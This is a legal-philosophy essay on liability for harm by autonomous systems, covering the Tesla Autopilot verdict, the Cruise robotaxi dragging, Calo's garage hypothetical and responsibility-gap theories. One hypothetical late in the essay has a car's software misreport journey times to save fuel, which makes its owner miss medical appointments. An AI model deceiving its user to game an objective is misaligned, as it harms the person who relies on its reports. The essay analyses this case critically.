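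The injury was also preventable. Chess pieces are light, so a gripper too weak to break a finger could still have lifted them. It is unclear from the organisers' remarks whether the robot mistook the finger for a piece or closed its gripper where it expected one. A limit on force would have protected the boy in either case, as well as an adult who reached over to straighten a pawn.

The injury therefore belongs in the robot's sphere of responsibility, even though the boy moved early. Lazarev seems to have partly agreed. The Washington Times (2022) reports that the organisers had rented the robot and that Lazarev thought its operators had apparently overlooked some safety flaws.

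### A dropped phone in Key Largo

George McGee's mistake was much worse than the boy's. On the night of 25 April 2019, he was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. McGee was on a barely lit two-lane road where Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

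McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which the car would cover in about 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot did display an alert when it shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash. By then the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, and even a driver who reacted in 0.75 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² would have needed about 85 metres to stop.

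On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable. According to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), the jurors awarded $129 million in compensation and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant, so he does not have to pay his share of this award, although he had already settled a separate claim.

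#### What each side said about foreseeability

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Under the Florida cases it cited, a manufacturer is not responsible for every misuse that consumers can invent, or for every foreseeable accident involving its product. McGee had driven that road dozens of times and knew about the stop sign. He had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal.

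The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads for which Tesla had not designed it, did too little to make sure that the driver was watching, and did not brake for obstacles outside its lane. According to Tesla's account of the closing arguments, the plaintiffs said that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, knew drivers would often ignore the warnings but did nothing about it. Michigan Public (2025) reports that their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also said the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people.

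Their best evidence came from McGee's car. A driver who ignored its warnings to pay attention got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot, but could get it back at once by shifting into Park and then Drive. McGee collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one earlier on the same trip. The court noted in its order that Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

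It would be hard to call his inattention unforeseeable after that. A designer normally has to foresee only what some driver might do, but Tesla had a record of what this driver kept doing. In the owner's manual, Tesla also told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads and only with full attention. A company does not usually print such a warning unless it expects some people to ignore it. Tesla even wrote in its motion that reckless drivers have existed for as long as cars have.

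#### Could Tesla have prevented the crash?

Tesla's stronger argument is that a different design would not have helped. Other drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot, and McGee might have dropped his phone in any car. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have stayed off his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable.

Tesla also had a good reason not to make the car brake for the Tahoe. Tesla said the car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", in which software collects data for future features but cannot steer or brake. If the car had braked for everything beside the road, it would sometimes have braked unnecessarily, and the car behind might have hit it. The car resembles the eldercare robot that hears a thud but has no software to interpret it, except that Tesla could explain why it had left the software out.

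This reason does not apply to the other two design complaints. A car can block Autopilot on country roads without being able to recognise a parked Tahoe. Tesla said that the plaintiffs' experts had not found a comparable 2019 car with all the features they wanted, but General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, had two of them. It worked only on mapped, divided highways, and it used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.

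A longer wait after a strikeout might have been an even simpler remedy. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought it would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. McGee had already had a strikeout on that trip, so if the wait had lasted until he got home, he would have been steering for himself when he dropped the phone. He might still have bent down, though people are less willing to take their eyes off the road when nothing else is steering. The judge left the question to the jury. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary from a defence law firm, says she concluded that stricter limits on where Autopilot could operate might have reduced foreseeable misuse.

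Autopilot's task included checking whether the driver, McGee, was paying attention, and the car could lock him out of Autopilot if he wasn't. A crash caused by an inattentive driver was therefore within the car's sphere of responsibility, even though most of the blame belongs to him.

The jury's percentages compare how badly McGee and Tesla behaved, not how much difference each made to whether the crash happened. Suppose either of two changes alone would have prevented the crash: McGee watching the road, or Tesla keeping Autopilot from running on that road. On Chockler and Halpern's definition, McGee and Tesla then each have a degree of responsibility of 1, whereas the jury's shares have to add up to 100%.

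#### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending.

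Several business groups support Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by offering fewer safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

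Driver assistance can change how people drive. McGee said he believed that the car would help him avoid collisions and would stop for a parked car. If a feature makes people more likely to look away from the road, that extra inattention is a risk of the feature, and its maker is in the best position to measure it. A court could hold the maker responsible for that extra risk without making it the insurer of every careless driver. This limit addresses the worry that companies would be discouraged from adding safety features if they had to pay when a driver looks for a phone, since the maker of an ordinary car pays nothing in that case. However, it is much harder to prove that the extra risk, rather than ordinary carelessness, killed a particular person.

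### The robotaxi that stopped and then drove on

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped on top of her, and then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with severe injuries.

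The Nissan's driver was not using the robotaxi, so his conduct was an intervening act rather than misuse. Cruise relied heavily on that act. A law firm's report for the company stated that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. That is true, but it is equally true of many accidents in which somebody else was also at fault.

Cruise also commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from both reports. The times below are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

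| Time | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
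| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

#### Was the impact the car's to avoid?

According to the technical review, the robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but few people could have braked that quickly. A driver with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds would have covered about 20 of the 21.5 feet available before starting to brake. So a competent and careful human who began reacting when she landed in front of the robotaxi would also have hit her.

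But a careful driver would have had reason to brake sooner, when the Nissan hit the pedestrian in the next lane. The robotaxi was then about 23 metres short of where it later struck her. At 17.6 mph, a driver who took 0.75 seconds to react and braked at 6 m/s² would have stopped in about 11 metres. Even according to the review, some drivers would have braked or swerved.

The robotaxi did not respond because its software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian, even though their predicted paths were consistent with a collision nearly two seconds before it happened. The software then lost track of her. The robotaxi had also been accelerating the whole time she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. Koopman points out that accelerating may have broken a California rule requiring drivers who approach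 someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other care.

One person at Cruise called tracking a pedestrian through such an accident an "insane hypothetical", and another said nobody would expect her to flip over the neighbouring car and land in the robotaxi's lane. Both were describing the causal pathway, which does not have to be foreseeable. The designers only needed to foresee that a pedestrian stuck in traffic in the next lane might suddenly end up in front of the robotaxi. Koopman gives a more ordinary example, in which the pedestrian notices the Nissan coming and runs back the way she came.

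Slowing down for a pedestrian stranded in the next lane would have helped in both versions, so a designer should treat the two versions as one danger, and the robotaxi was probably responsible for avoiding the impact. Some doubt remains, because a car that slowed for everyone in a neighbouring lane would make little progress in a city. But the robotaxi at least had to react when another car hit one of those people.

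#### Why the dragging is a clearer case

The robotaxi's responsibility for the dragging is much clearer. The Nissan's driver had put the woman in danger, but nothing he did made the robotaxi start moving again. It had stopped, and she would have been safer if it had stayed still.

The software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the robotaxi's side. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi started moving again to reach a "minimal risk condition", which in this case meant pulling out of the traffic. It had braked because something that might be a person was in its way, but the software was no longer tracking where that person was. The left-hand camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, and a front wheel spun because her body was holding the robotaxi back. The software never detected that she was there, but the wheel spin eventually made the robotaxi stop.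 Without the wheel spin, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Even the review commissioned by Cruise found that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. The review found no failed hardware or software, which strengthens the case for holding the designers responsible, because the robotaxi was doing more or less what they had built it to do. A rule that a car must stop after a collision it can detect, such as the one in UN Regulation No. 157, would not be enough unless it also required the car to stay where it is.

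Staying put would have had very few drawbacks. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the robotaxi within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for their confirmation, or by keeping a safety driver on board. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised them for blocking traffic. Clearing the road quickly is reasonable after a breakdown, but a car that has just hit something it classifies as a person should stay where it is, even if it blocks the road, until somebody has looked underneath.

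Koopman relies on two reports that Cruise commissioned, one of them heavily redacted in places, and he advises readers to assume that both present the company as favorably as possible. That makes their admissions about the dragging more convincing.

Cruise's managers were responsible for how they disclosed the accident as well as for the car's design. When they met state and federal regulators the next day, they did not volunteer that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and the video they showed journalists ended at the impact. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

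### How people blame a driver and a machine

Cruise's emphasis on the Nissan may have been good public relations, because people seem to blame a machine less when a human also made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people divide blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. It had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants assigned less blame and less causal responsibility to the machine.

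Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars. American juries decide many claims over such faults, so lawsuits might not put enough pressure on manufacturers, and national safety rules might work better.

The verdict against Tesla fits this finding only in part. The jurors put twice as much responsibility on McGee as on Tesla, and in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury did not blame Tesla, though the driver in that case had been drinking. But McGee was speeding and not looking at the road, so jurors with no bias might also have blamed him more. The $200 million in punitive damages was also a strong reaction. The jurors had heard weeks of evidence about what Tesla knew, whereas participants in an experiment judge a machine from a short description. People may forgive a machine for an error and still be angry with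 a company that expected the error and did nothing about it.

Awad and colleagues' case for national rules is stronger if it rests on speed. The crash in Key Largo happened in April 2019, and the appeal was still undecided more than seven years later. Regulators were also slow, but in December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. That was 20 months before the jury in Miami reached its verdict.

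## The car that runs its engine in a closed garage

A machine can also cause harm by doing something its designers never imagined, without any driver or bystander acting first. Ryan Calo, a professor who teaches accident law and studies driverless cars, described such a case in Communications of the ACM in 2018.

Calo imagines a time when driverless cars are common and safer than human drivers. One manufacturer sells a hybrid, a car with both a petrol engine and a battery, and gives its software the goal of using fuel more efficiently. The software may experiment with how the car runs, as long as it follows the rules of the road and does what passengers expect. After about a month, one car learns that it performs better overall if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage. The exhaust kills everyone in the household. In court, the designers say they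 had thought about crashes and about passengers stranded without fuel, but never about carbon monoxide poisoning.

Calo expects American courts to handle driverless crashes without much trouble. A car's job is to carry people safely, so when it crashes, judges can hold its builder liable. He thinks the case of a car that runs its engine in a closed garage is harder because the designers may not have been able to foresee even the category of harm. According to Calo, courts require a foreseeable category of harm even under strict liability, where the victims' relatives would not have to prove carelessness. If he is right, the relatives may have no claim against anyone. He suggests that courts may eventually have to stop using foreseeability to limit liability for machines that adapt.

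### The blasting and the mink

Citing a 1954 decision from the state of Washington, Calo explains that a company that demolishes a building with explosives is liable if underground vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, however careful it was. But it is not liable if the vibrations cause mink on a nearby farm to eat their young, because nobody could have foreseen that type of harm.

Justice Hamley's (1954) opinion in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* describes a rather different case. In May 1951 a logging company was blasting a road through the hills about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. The mink had just given birth and were easily alarmed. The explosions rattled boxes on the cages, and the mothers ran back and forth and killed 35 or 40 of their kittens. The ranch manager told the company, which cut its usual charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14 but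 kept blasting, because stopping for several weeks would have pushed the logging into another season. Foster claimed only for kittens that died after this conversation. He won $1,953.68 at trial but lost on appeal.

The company could foresee the deaths, since the ranch manager had told it that they were happening. Foster still lost, because the court held that strict liability covers only harm from the risks that make an activity exceptionally dangerous. For blasting, those risks are that debris and shock waves will injure people or damage property, and they do not include noise upsetting mink. The court also thought that the vibration at that distance was a normal part of local life, and it blamed the loss on the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink".

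Foster might have won on a different theory, such as trespass, if the facts had supported it. Hamley also mentioned a Washington statute that required notice of blasting within 1,500 feet of a fur farm at certain times of year. The legislators who wrote it had plainly foreseen that explosions disturb mink.

The decision therefore supports Calo less than it first appears to. The court applied something close to the risk standard. Under that standard, the relevant question for the garage is why it is dangerous to let software control a petrol engine, and part of the answer is that engines produce poisonous exhaust. A family asleep upstairs is also much more ordinary than a neighbouring mink ranch.

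Calo could reply that if courts ever impose strict liability on driverless cars, they will do it because of crashes, and that poisoning is not a risk of driving. This reply is fair if the dangerous activity is selling a car that drives itself, but much less convincing if the activity is selling a car that controls when its engine starts.

### An old danger by a new route

Drivers have known for generations that an engine running in a closed garage can kill people, and owners' manuals warn against it. People have died after forgetting to switch off a car with a push-button start. A hybrid left on may even start its engine by itself when the battery runs low. The only new element in Calo's example is the car's reason for running the engine.

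Whether the designers could foresee the deaths depends on how somebody describes them.

| Description of the harm | Could the designers foresee it? |
|---|---|
| The car hurts somebody | Yes, but this would make almost any accident foreseeable |
| Exhaust from an engine running indoors poisons somebody | Yes |
| A driverless car poisons its owners while it is parked | Perhaps not, if the designers thought only about driving |
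| A car learns that a full battery improves its efficiency, charges itself overnight and poisons the household | No |

The broadest description of the harm is useless, and the most detailed one describes the causal pathway, which does not have to be foreseeable. The dispute is between "exhaust poisoning" and "poisoning by a parked driverless car". The designers in Calo's example sort harms by what the car was doing at the time, and they had not considered a parked car. But people usually classify injuries by their physical cause, so exhaust poisoning is the more natural category.

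Considering precautions leads to the same conclusion, as it did for the exploding lamp in *Hughes*. A carbon monoxide sensor that cut off the engine would protect a family from both a forgetful driver and a car that starts its engine on its own. So would a rule that a parked car may not start its engine unless somebody in it asks.

The designers' mistake was also fairly ordinary. Burning petrol all night probably counts as efficient only if the software leaves that petrol out of its calculation. The designers had given the car a goal and much freedom, and they set limits only for the road and the passengers. They could have noticed, without predicting what the car would do, that they had set no limits for when it was parked. For example, they could have listed the parts the software controls and considered what each can do to a person. The engine can poison people, the wheels can run them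 over, the doors can trap them and the battery can burn them. This list is short, and it stays true whatever leads the software to use those parts.

The deaths fall within the car's sphere of responsibility because managing the fuel and the battery was part of its task, it could have left the engine off, and this kind of harm was foreseeable.

Calo's real examples of surprising machines also involve familiar harms. A Twitter bot threatened violence against a fashion show in Amsterdam, Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust within hours of its release, and trading algorithms helped cause a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index within minutes in 2010. Nobody predicted these events in detail, but threats, hateful speech and market losses were well-known dangers.

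Calo's general worry still applies if we change the example. Suppose the same car also tells its owner how long each journey will take. It learns that exaggerating the time often keeps her at home, which saves a lot of fuel. As a result, she misses several hospital appointments, and her kidney disease gets worse. The engine, wheels, doors and battery did not injure her, so the designers' list would not have helped. Hardly anyone would think of untreated kidney disease as a danger of fuel-saving software. One could call it "harm from misleading information", which is foreseeable, but that category is so broad that it would also cover a mistaken weather forecast. This case is therefore a harder test than the garage case for any theory of unforeseen harm.

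### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the "responsibility gap", in 2004. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because those parties can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine learns while in use, nobody can predict or control its behaviour well enough to deserve the blame, and the machine cannot deserve it either.

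*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow that shows how uncomfortable this result can be. An autonomous military aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has made no targeting error and has not misunderstood its orders. A human pilot would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whether the programmer, the officer who ordered the aircraft's use or anyone else should stand trial for its decision.

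*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews similar arguments about negligence by several legal scholars. Yavar Bathaee doubts that a "reasonable person" can foresee what an AI system will do if its builders cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can predict all the ways a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests and safeguards would be enough. Victims may also be unable to prove that anybody was at fault if they cannot reconstruct how the system reached its decision.

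The difficulty with evidence is serious, but the argument from prediction rests on a confusion between not knowing what a machine will do and not knowing what harm it could do. A dog's owner may not know when it will bite but still knows that dogs bite. The designers of the garage car did not know when it would start its engine, but they knew what exhaust does to people. Being unable to predict a machine's behaviour creates a responsibility gap only when it also prevents people from knowing what harm the machine could do, as it arguably did with the missed appointments. The gap is therefore real but narrower than Matthias's argument suggests.

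Zoe Porter, who led the paper *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, offers a way to reduce it further in her doctoral thesis on moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems. She traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate a task to the system, even if they later neither controlled nor knew what it did. They also deserve blame if their purpose in delegating the task did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

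Under Porter's approach, the garage is an easy case. A small saving in fuel does not justify letting a car run its engine unsupervised all night, especially when a simple restriction would have removed the danger. By contrast, a hospital might have an excellent reason to let software decide which ambulance to send. If the software caused a death in a way that nobody foresaw, the people who delegated the decision would be responsible for the death but might not be to blame.

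Her approach requires people to weigh a risk they cannot fully describe, but they will have some evidence, such as how often earlier versions of the system surprised them in tests. If a car's software found a strange new way to save fuel during each week of its trials, the manufacturer should expect another soon after the car goes on sale.

### Is a foreseeable category enough?

Some lawyers think courts can apply existing law to unforeseen behaviour if they describe harms broadly enough. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold AI developers liable if they could reasonably anticipate the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks a developer or user can be negligent if the category of harm was foreseeable.

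Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that many scholars exaggerate how different AI is from other products. It can be hard to prove that an AI system caused an injury, but it can be equally hard to prove that a doctor's treatment made a patient worse, and courts have long decided such cases. Herbosch accepts, however, that complex and opaque systems call for some changes. For example, he would let courts treat inadequate training data, like a bad weld, as a manufacturing defect.

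He also wants the law to consider how much control the victim had. A driver chooses to use an automated car, but a hospital patient may not know that an AI system is involved in their care. In Calo's example, the victims could include both the parent who chose to buy the car and the children asleep upstairs, who had no choice.

Weil and Herbosch's approach handles the garage case without new law, because exhaust poisoning is a foreseeable category of harm. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the category. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu cites, point out that it is unclear how courts will do this, and two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident. The approach probably would not help the patient who missed her appointments, unless a court accepted a category that excluded almost nothing.

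### Opacity as a choice

Abungu agrees with Weil and Herbosch that a general category should be enough, but gives a different reason and proposes a more specific reform. The reform would apply when an AI agent working with little or no human oversight injures someone and the victim sues the agent's developer for negligence.

American courts can consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence claim. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach was connected closely enough to the injury to count as its proximate cause. Abungu thinks juries treat both sides reasonably fairly, and proposes changing only the judge's decision about duty.

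States approach that decision differently. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable at this stage, and courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against one. Courts in New York and some other states look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu worries that judges who do this will dismiss claims before a jury can hear them. Kentucky's courts moved away from that approach because judges had been ending too many cases early.

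Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state that examines the details, the developer could argue that the mistake arose from an unusual interaction between its software and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer would have predicted. The judge might then end the case. Under Abungu's proposal, a personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent would be enough at this stage. ("Misalignment" means the agent behaved in a way that conflicts with what people intended.) The developer could still tell the jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the death was not a foreseeable result of its actions.

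Abungu justifies this change by arguing that developers choose to make AI systems opaque and unpredictable. Every engineer decides what a design leaves unspecified. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers likewise choose large neural networks over simpler models that people can understand, because the networks perform better. They also choose to give a system a goal and let it find its own methods instead of specifying each step. Since developers benefit from these choices, Abungu thinks it unfair for them to escape liability on the ground that nobody can predict the result.

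Abungu rejects the objection that unpredictability is inherent in the technology rather than chosen by developers, arguing that developers could reduce it by considering more than performance when they design a system. AI companies do spend a great deal on research into how their models work, but Abungu regards this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. Using the same methods as the rest of the industry does not help them either, because courts have often held that an industry's customs fell short of reasonable care.

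The argument is less persuasive when there is no transparent alternative. Nobody knows how to build a safe driverless car from a short list of rules that a person can read, so the manufacturer must either sell an opaque car or sell none. If the opaque car crashes less often than human drivers do, selling it may well be right. But the manufacturer can still put simple limits around software it does not understand. A switch that prevents a parked car from starting its engine works however complicated the software is. Failing to fit one is a choice in Abungu's sense, and a jury could assess that choice without knowing anything about neural networks.

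Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two scholars of accident law, object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make anyone more careful, because people cannot take precautions against something they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter to the jury, and that developers might respond with general precautions such as more transparent models. This is plausible, because a carmaker that expects something to go wrong but doesn't know what can still run longer trials and give the software less freedom.

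However, Abungu's reform would make little difference in the garage case. A carmaker plainly owes some duty to the people in a customer's house, and Cardozo held in 1916 that a car manufacturer's duty could extend beyond the buyer. Calo's problem arises later, at proximate cause, where a claim can fail because the type of injury or the chain of events was unexpected. Abungu would not change that stage. The patient who missed her appointments would have more to gain, since a judge might otherwise dismiss her claim immediately. She could still lose before the jury, but she would have a better chance of finding out whether the company had noticed the false journey times.

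### Duties that do not depend on prediction

Some proposals put less weight on what a company could foresee and more on what it did to find out. Omri Rachum-Twaig, writing in the *University of Illinois Law Review* in 2020, doubts that existing models of tort liability suit robots whose behaviour nobody can forecast. He would supplement them with fixed duties for companies to monitor their robots, build in an emergency stop, and keep supporting and updating the software. Courts would presume a company negligent if it breached these duties, and apply the ordinary rules if it met them.

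Monitoring might have saved the family, who were asleep and could not have used an emergency stop. A manufacturer that receives data from its cars could set an alert for any engine that runs for an hour while the car is parked. Monitoring could also help with the missed appointments, even though nobody had foreseen them. When the owner did travel, the car would have arrived much earlier than it had predicted, and an engineer could have noticed the pattern and investigated. However, the manufacturer would have to collect detailed records of where people go and when they decide to stay at home.

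Calo similarly recommends more testing in simulations and in places such as the artificial city that the University of Michigan built for driverless cars. He also wants outside researchers to be able to test products already on sale without fear of a lawsuit. Because companies stay connected to their products, a machine could check with a person before it tries something new. Asking permission to run the engine that night would have been enough to save the household.

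In the draft article *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane explains why companies may not take such steps voluntarily. People are bad at predicting harmful AI behaviour because it often differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. A system's creators could foresee much more of it if they spent enough time and money studying the system, but they currently have the least incentive to do so. A company that never looks for dangerous behaviour can truthfully say it did not know of any. Rane therefore wants courts to consider how responsibly each party acted, given what it knew about the system's tendencies.

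Rane proposes two questions for courts and regulators that have to decide whether an AI system's behaviour was reasonably foreseeable:

- Could unpredictable behaviour lead to serious harm in this use?
- Can a person override an unreasonable decision?

For the garage car, the answer to the first question is yes, because a running engine can kill people, and the answer to the second is no, because everyone who could have turned it off was asleep. Both answers count against the manufacturer, which could have worked them out before selling the car. The questions are less helpful for the missed appointments. The owner could easily have ignored the car's estimate and set off anyway, but she had no reason to think it was false. The power to override a machine is of little use to a person if the machine also controls the information they need to decide when to use it.

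Rane also proposes that courts presume AI should not make decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people. By itself, this presumption would rule out driverless cars and surgical robots. But companies could rebut it, for instance by publishing a full analysis of how the system behaves or by having independent testers try it on a representative range of real uses. The proposal would give companies a reason to look for dangers they might prefer not to know about. Rane cites the Autopilot verdict as a case in which a jury rejected a company's attempt to blame the driver, though the rejection was only partial.

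### Paying without fault

A simpler way to protect victims would be to make companies pay for any harm their AI systems cause, even if nobody was careless. *The railway and the balloon*, a netwars blog post about the We Robot conference, reports that Calo and Veronica Paternolli asked there whether AI is more like a nineteenth-century balloon or a railway. Balloonists could not control where they landed, and American law at the time made them pay for the damage however careful they had been. Railways were more disruptive but also more predictable, so their operators had to pay only if they were negligent.

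A balloonist could foresee the harm without being able to predict his path, because he knew he would land in somebody's garden but not whose. The garage car is similar, so strict liability for exhaust poisoning would be easy to justify. The missed appointments have no equivalent in ballooning. If Calo is right that strict liability also requires a foreseeable category of harm, the patient might recover nothing even under the rule applied to the balloonist.

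In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, an article in a Boston College journal, Henderson (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms. He argues that AI systems are not equally dangerous, since a treadmill that uses AI does not pose the same risk as a demolition robot. He also thinks negligence and product liability are flexible enough for most cases, as they have been for earlier technologies. He would use specific legislation for systems that could cause a catastrophe, and leave insurance to compensate most victims of harms that are nobody's legal fault. Finally, he argues that no theory of accident law could justify one set of rules for AI and another for everything else.

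The last argument is somewhat persuasive in the garage case. A child suffers the same poisoning whether her father forgot to turn off the engine or the software turned it on. The same sensor would have saved her in either case, so it would be odd if the manufacturer's liability for leaving it out depended on which had happened. Insurance could also pay for the kidney patient's treatment without a decision on whether her illness was foreseeable. But insurance would give the manufacturer little reason to correct the journey times unless the insurer charged it more when it misled customers.

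Champagne and Tonkens try to solve the moral problem rather than the financial one. Under their "blank check" proposal, someone must publicly agree to answer for whatever an autonomous robot does before anyone may activate it. That person is responsible even for harm they neither caused nor foresaw. Champagne and Tonkens first suggested this for military robots, with a high-ranking person accepting responsibility, and now extend it to all robots. They think it is fairer than choosing somebody to blame afterward, because the person agreed in advance and could have refused. It might also deter people from activating dangerous machines.

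Champagne and Tonkens compare vouching for a robot to existing ways of vouching for others, such as guaranteeing a grown child's mortgage. The comparison supports a duty to pay better than it supports blame. If the child stops paying, the bank may demand the money from the parents, but nobody thinks the parents did anything wrong. Maximilian Kiener argues more generally that a person who is not at fault cannot become a fitting target of blame merely by declaring that they accept it. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would never have acted if the person had not vouched for it, and that this indirect fault is enough when there is no other kind. But a person can vouch for a robot after years of careful testing, and it seems harsh to punish them for a disaster nobody could have anticipated.

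Deciding who should sign is also a practical problem. A manufacturer would probably prefer its customers to sign, perhaps by ticking a box the first time they start the car. The father in the garage case would then have accepted responsibility for his own family's deaths. Calo doubts that companies can transfer unlimited responsibility to owners through terms of service, and Champagne and Tonkens think someone who helped build the robot would be a natural choice to vouch for it. A senior executive at the manufacturer would be a much better choice than a customer, because she could delay the sale until she was satisfied with the tests.

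The proposal may not apply to the garage car, though. Champagne and Tonkens intend it only for robots so autonomous that nobody can connect a particular person to a particular act. The car's designers chose its goal, gave it control of the engine and left out a restriction that would have prevented the deaths. People can hold the designers responsible for those decisions even if nobody agreed in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the car did.

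### What California's AB 316 rules out

A narrower California law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers lawsuits against defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added the section, which the law firm Baker Botts says took effect on 1 January 2026.

The same section lets a defendant raise any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence that other people were at fault. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) did not contain these words when Assembly Member Maggy Krell introduced it in January 2025. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even when relevant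 to causation or foreseeability. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), amendments on 2 September clarified what defendants could still present. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 78 votes to 0, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the bill became law on 13 October.

The Senate analysis reported no known case of a defendant succeeding with the forbidden defence, but it described one attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he applied, the airline refused and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

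AB 316 is most useful against attempts to treat a machine's decision as an intervening act. In a case where mink killed their young after blasting, a Utah court held that the mother's act had broken the chain of causation. A company might similarly argue that its car's software broke the chain by running the engine, as if a stranger had started it. In California, the company can no longer use the car's autonomy as a defence in this way. The question remains open enough elsewhere that *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper on whether developers, deployers and users can blame a system's autonomy.

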